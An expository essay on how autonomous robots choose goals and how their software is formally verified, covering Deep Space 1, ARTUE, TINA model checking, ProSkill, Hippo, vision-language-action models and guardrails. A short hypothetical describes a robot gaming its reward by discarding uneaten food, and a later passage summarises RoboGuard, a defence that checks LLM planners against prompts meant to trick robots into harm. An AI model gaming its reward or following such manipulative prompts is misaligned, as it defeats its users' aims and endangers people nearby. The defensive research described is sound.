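The Mission Manager on Deep Space 1 did a limited form of this. Ground controllers stored the mission's goals in a file, and the Mission Manager selected the ones for the next planning window and passed them to the planner. Ingrand and Ghallab say a window lasted one to two weeks, whereas Bernard and colleagues say typically several days. In the experiment, the file contained just two goals: to spend an hour a day on navigation, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

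The planner could also reject low-priority goals that it couldn't achieve. For example, the spacecraft had time to photograph only some of the asteroids that its navigation software requested. Controllers could change the goals during the flight, but the Mission Manager couldn't generate goals itself.

A more recent NASA system, running on the four Starling satellites, also starts from a list of tasks. According to Mars Daily, it chooses a plan for the group based on what each satellite can observe and that satellite's priorities, and helps the group respond to changes and problems.

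ARTUE, another system that Ingrand and Ghallab discuss, can generate new goals. When an observation differs from what it expected, it looks for an explanation, then uses user-defined knowledge to generate a goal that suits the explanation. Suppose a domestic robot worked this way and found smoke where it expected steam. It might infer that the soup had boiled dry, and a rule about fire hazards would then give it the goal of taking the pan off the heat. It would also have to decide whether to postpone dinner. If it wrongly attributed the smoke to a candle someone had just blown out, the rule might produce no goal.

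It seems to follow that a robot that can change its goals is harder to predict unless the rules for changing them are explicit, though Ingrand and Ghallab do not make this claim. People who know a robot's goal can predict much of what it will do without seeing its plan. For instance, a robot serving dinner is unlikely to start vacuuming the stairs. If the robot can change its goal, people also need to know what would make it do so and what it might do instead.

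The operators of Deep Space 1 could read the complete list of goals. ARTUE's users can inspect the knowledge that produces new goals, but they may not know when a particular goal will appear, because that depends on how the system explains its observations. If nobody had written down the rules for changing goals, people could learn them only by watching the robot, and they might never see the rare emergencies in which a change of goal matters most.

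Fixing a robot's goals permanently wouldn't necessarily make it easier to predict. Most people would expect it to stop serving dinner if a pan caught fire, so they would be surprised if it carried on.

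## Can such a robot be verified and predicted, even when parts of it are learned?

People can sometimes use a model of a robot's software to predict how the robot will behave in a rare emergency they may never see. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check that the model has a stated property, such as never deadlocking (having parts of the program wait for each other forever). Runtime verification checks stated properties while the robot is running.

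### What the survey claims

Ingrand and Ghallab say that safety-critical uses of robots demand formal methods, but that researchers seldom verify a robot's models once they have combined them into its overall behaviour. How hard verification is depends partly on how engineers represent the robot's know-how. They can check automata and Petri nets with established methods, but handwritten procedures like those in PRS are hard to verify. Mixing several representations in one robot also makes it harder to show that its models are consistent.

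Ingrand and Ghallab's account seems to imply that explicit models make a robot easier to verify, because engineers can check the models. But a robot with explicit models isn't necessarily dependable, since its models can be consistent and still leave out something important, such as a toddler in the kitchen. Ingrand and Ghallab offer neither a theory of when people should trust a robot nor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

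### Starting at the bottom

Much of Ingrand's work since the survey has been on verification. In *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software*, Ingrand argues that people, insurers and certification agencies are unlikely to let autonomous systems fly or drive without proof that their most critical software is reliable. Aircraft, trains and nuclear plants already need certified software.

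Ingrand argues in *Verification of Autonomous Robots* that verification should begin with the platform's software rather than with deliberation, where the robot makes its choices. Engineers can already verify most of the models used in deliberation, "learned models aside", but have done much less to verify the components that read sensors and drive motors. Ingrand calls this bottom-up approach more modest than starting from a specification of the whole robot.

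There is still a lot to verify. In a talk also called *Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Ingrand (2019) described Minnie, a robot that patrols the laboratory's car park and can travel at 8 metres per second. Its platform software has nine components and about 200,000 lines of code, including libraries.

### A stop request in 72 milliseconds

LAAS engineers describe each component in GenoM, a tool that generates the working software from the description. They divide an activity, such as driving to a position, into short pieces of ordinary code. For each piece, they state the longest time it can take, the data it shares and the pieces that may run next.

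GenoM can also translate the description into Fiacre, a formal language for concurrent processes with time limits. A compiler turns the Fiacre model into a Petri net with timing, and the TINA tools explore every state the net can reach. Because time is continuous, the net has infinitely many exact states, so TINA groups them into a finite number of classes.

Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, applied this method to the navigation software of a wheeled robot called Mana. To find out how long the robot might take to stop sending speeds to its motors after a stop request, they added a small observer process to the model. The observer starts timing when the request arrives and enters an error state if a deadline passes before the speeds stop. TINA then only has to check whether the model can reach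 that state.

TINA established in about 3 minutes, by building nearly 1.5 million classes, that the order to stop always reaches the motors within 72 milliseconds. With a deadline of 71 milliseconds, it found a sequence of events in which the order arrives too late. At 2 metres per second, the robot may therefore travel 0.072 × 2 = 0.144 metres before its motors receive the order, and it still has to brake. Tests on the real robot could have measured a typical delay, but they would have produced the worst one only by luck.

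Foughali and colleagues also found good evidence that checking parts separately isn't enough. When they modelled each of the four components alone, every task finished within its allotted period. When they combined the components, every task except the one that plans the robot's motion could overrun, because the components had to wait for one another to release shared data. No task could wait forever, so an overrun might be tolerable. The task that passes speeds to the motors stopped overrunning when they doubled its 50-millisecond period.

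### Flying the model

*Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) extends the method from the platform to acting. Earlier attempts to verify PRS procedures had remained theoretical. Ingrand's new language, ProSkill, keeps much of the style of PRS but leaves out features that would make programs harder to check, such as skills that call themselves. TINA can't check the parts of a program that depend on decimal numbers or text.

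In ProSkill, the skill for a drone's takeoff requires the drone to be stationary on the ground, with a good battery and a known position. The battery must not become critical during the takeoff, which should last between 1 and 3 seconds. The skill also lists the possible results: the drone reaches its altitude, stays on the ground, or ends up in the air in an unsafe condition.

ProSkill automatically produces two versions of the Fiacre model. In the version for TINA, the takeoff can end in any of these ways at any moment in the allowed interval, and events such as a critical battery can occur at any time. The version for Hippo, an engine that runs Fiacre models on the robot, calls the real takeoff command and waits for its result.

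Ingrand tested this on a short survey mission, in which the drone takes off, flies to two points while its camera records, and lands. TINA took 112 hours to build the model's 1.5 billion classes. It showed that the condition that must hold throughout the landing can never fail. This was puzzling until Ingrand checked the code and found that nothing in this mission could make the condition false. A programmer would want to know this, because a safeguard that can never be triggered may be harmless or a mistake. TINA also showed that the mission could exceed its 120-second time limit, because the drone may wait indefinitely to establish its position.

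Engineers often verify a model and then run code that may behave slightly differently. Hladik, Ingrand and colleagues (2021), in *Hippo*, call this a dangerous gap between what designers mean, what they verify and what the machine does. Hippo narrows the gap because the robot runs the model itself. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2023), in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*, used it for a drone's flight controller. They explain that engineers can then add runtime checks to the model, such as checks that prevent a collision or trigger an emergency landing.

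A formal model can run fast enough to control a drone. According to LAAS-CNRS's page *Decisional Architectures*, Hippo has run the full model of the components on a drone's onboard computer and controlled the drone at 10 kHz. The skills run at only 100 Hz, and Ingrand has run their model alongside the components' model, each on its own engine. But Ingrand thinks verifying the two as a single model before a flight is unlikely to work, because each already has almost too many states, so the survey's criticism of combined models still applies to this drone.

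Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, has since applied the same translation to behaviour trees. This may be more useful in practice than a new language, because many roboticists already write behaviour trees and could verify them without learning Fiacre.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a model and depends on that model's assumptions. The 72-millisecond limit, for example, holds only if each piece of code finishes within its stated time and the computer has a separate processor core for every task. Foughali and colleagues acknowledge that robots seldom have that many cores.

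The Fiacre model also leaves out most of what happens inside each piece of code. It includes how long Mana takes to compute a speed and what may happen next, but not whether the speed is sensible. If engineers replaced that code with a neural network, the same proof could still show that the robot obeys a stop request in time, but not how well it drives.

Engineers also have to decide what can happen in the robot's surroundings. By default, ProSkill lets any event occur at any time, which is cautious but produces a huge number of states. A programmer can reduce that number by ruling some events out, but the proof then doesn't cover them. For example, a proof that relies on a battery always reading "low" before "critical" doesn't cover an old battery that fails suddenly in the cold.

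Runtime verification can catch some of these mistakes. Hippo reports an error if the battery reading changes in a way the programmer ruled out, or if a takeoff lasts 5 seconds. But it relies on the same sensors as the rest of the robot. The software represents uncertainty about the drone's position with only three values: valid, coarse and invalid. If it labels a wrong position as valid, the drone can fly into a tree without failing any check.

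### Learning a model, or learning to choose

Ingrand and Ghallab regard models as a bottleneck for deliberation. Engineers have to write them by hand, so a robot that could learn them would be much easier to deploy. In 2014, however, learning worked mainly at the sensory-motor level, where a robot might improve a movement through practice.

One difficulty Ingrand and Ghallab point out is specifying a reward function, which gives the robot a numerical score for what it does. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time. For example, a domestic robot that earns a point for every empty plate after dinner can score highly by throwing the food away before anyone has eaten.

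Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2025) discuss how a robot can act with each of the main kinds of model, plan with it and learn it in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, the successor to their 2016 textbook. With operational models, for example, a planner simulates the alternative procedures for a task to find which is likely to work best, and the robot uses the results to train a function that can choose a procedure when there is no time to simulate.

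This kind of learning should be fairly easy to combine with formal verification, because people can still read the procedures. An engineer can have TINA treat the learned choice as arbitrary, as it treats the result of a takeoff. If the drone always lands when its battery is critical, whichever procedure it chooses, nobody needs to understand how the learned function chooses. But TINA then has more possibilities to explore, and it may find failures that depend on choices the function would never make.

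That approach doesn't help much if a network produces the movements directly, since there are no written procedures to check. LAAS-CNRS lists verifying learned models, for both perception and decision making, as an unsolved challenge. It says small changes in the input can cause false positives, which rule these models out for critical systems.

### One network that plans and moves

Robots increasingly use such networks anyway. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

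Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested one of these models in homes that were not in its training data. The model, described in *π0.5* (2025), learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks and a much larger amount of other data, including recordings of other robots and material from the web. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. The researchers varied the number of places in the household recordings from 3 to 104. With all 104, the robot did about as well in unfamiliar homes as a version that had trained on data from those homes.

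This is a strong reply to the idea that a robot must reason explicitly when its designers can't foresee every situation, since nobody wrote a skill for each kitchen. A single network also has no separate descriptive and operational models that might disagree about whether opening a door requires a free hand.

The researchers then tested how much the written subtasks helped. The full model did best, even outperforming a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. A version that had trained on examples of subtasks but generated movements directly when it ran came second. Using GPT-4, a general language model, to choose the subtasks gave the worst results. So a separate planner can be worse than none if it has no information about what the robot can do, and much of the benefit of planning may come from training.

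The best version in the experiment still selected what to do before determining how to do it, so the experiment doesn't show that the roles have disappeared. But its subtasks are much less informative than the steps of a conventional plan. An observer can tell roughly what to expect from "Pick up the plate", but the subtask has no stated preconditions or effects for a monitor to check, and the network may produce a movement that doesn't match it.

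Success in familiar conditions can also be a poor guide to what such a model will do when conditions change. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took models that did well on a set of simulated manipulation tasks and changed one aspect of the tasks at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting position could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore them altogether. These were simulations, and broader training may make later models less fragile.

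Another option is to let a learned model plan and to check the plan before the robot acts. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which does this for robots whose planner is a large language model. RoboGuard uses a second language model, shielded from prompts designed to trick the planner into doing harm, to turn general safety rules into temporal logic formulas that suit the robot's surroundings. A formal method then compares the plan with the formulas and changes the plan if they conflict. In tests with such prompts, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

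That is a large improvement, and it supports keeping explicit checks even when a learned model does the planning. The result is still far weaker than TINA's for the stop request, because the formal method can guarantee only that the plan satisfies formulas written by a language model. If the language model overlooks a person in a doorway, the plan may satisfy every formula and still be dangerous.

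Ingrand suggests using verified skills as a "safety bag" around learned components. For example, a network might control the arm of a domestic robot while a verified skill monitors the distance to the nearest person and stops the arm if anyone comes too close. People would then know that the arm should stop when they get too close, even if they couldn't predict its other movements. But this works only if the robot detects the person, and the detector is probably a learned network too.
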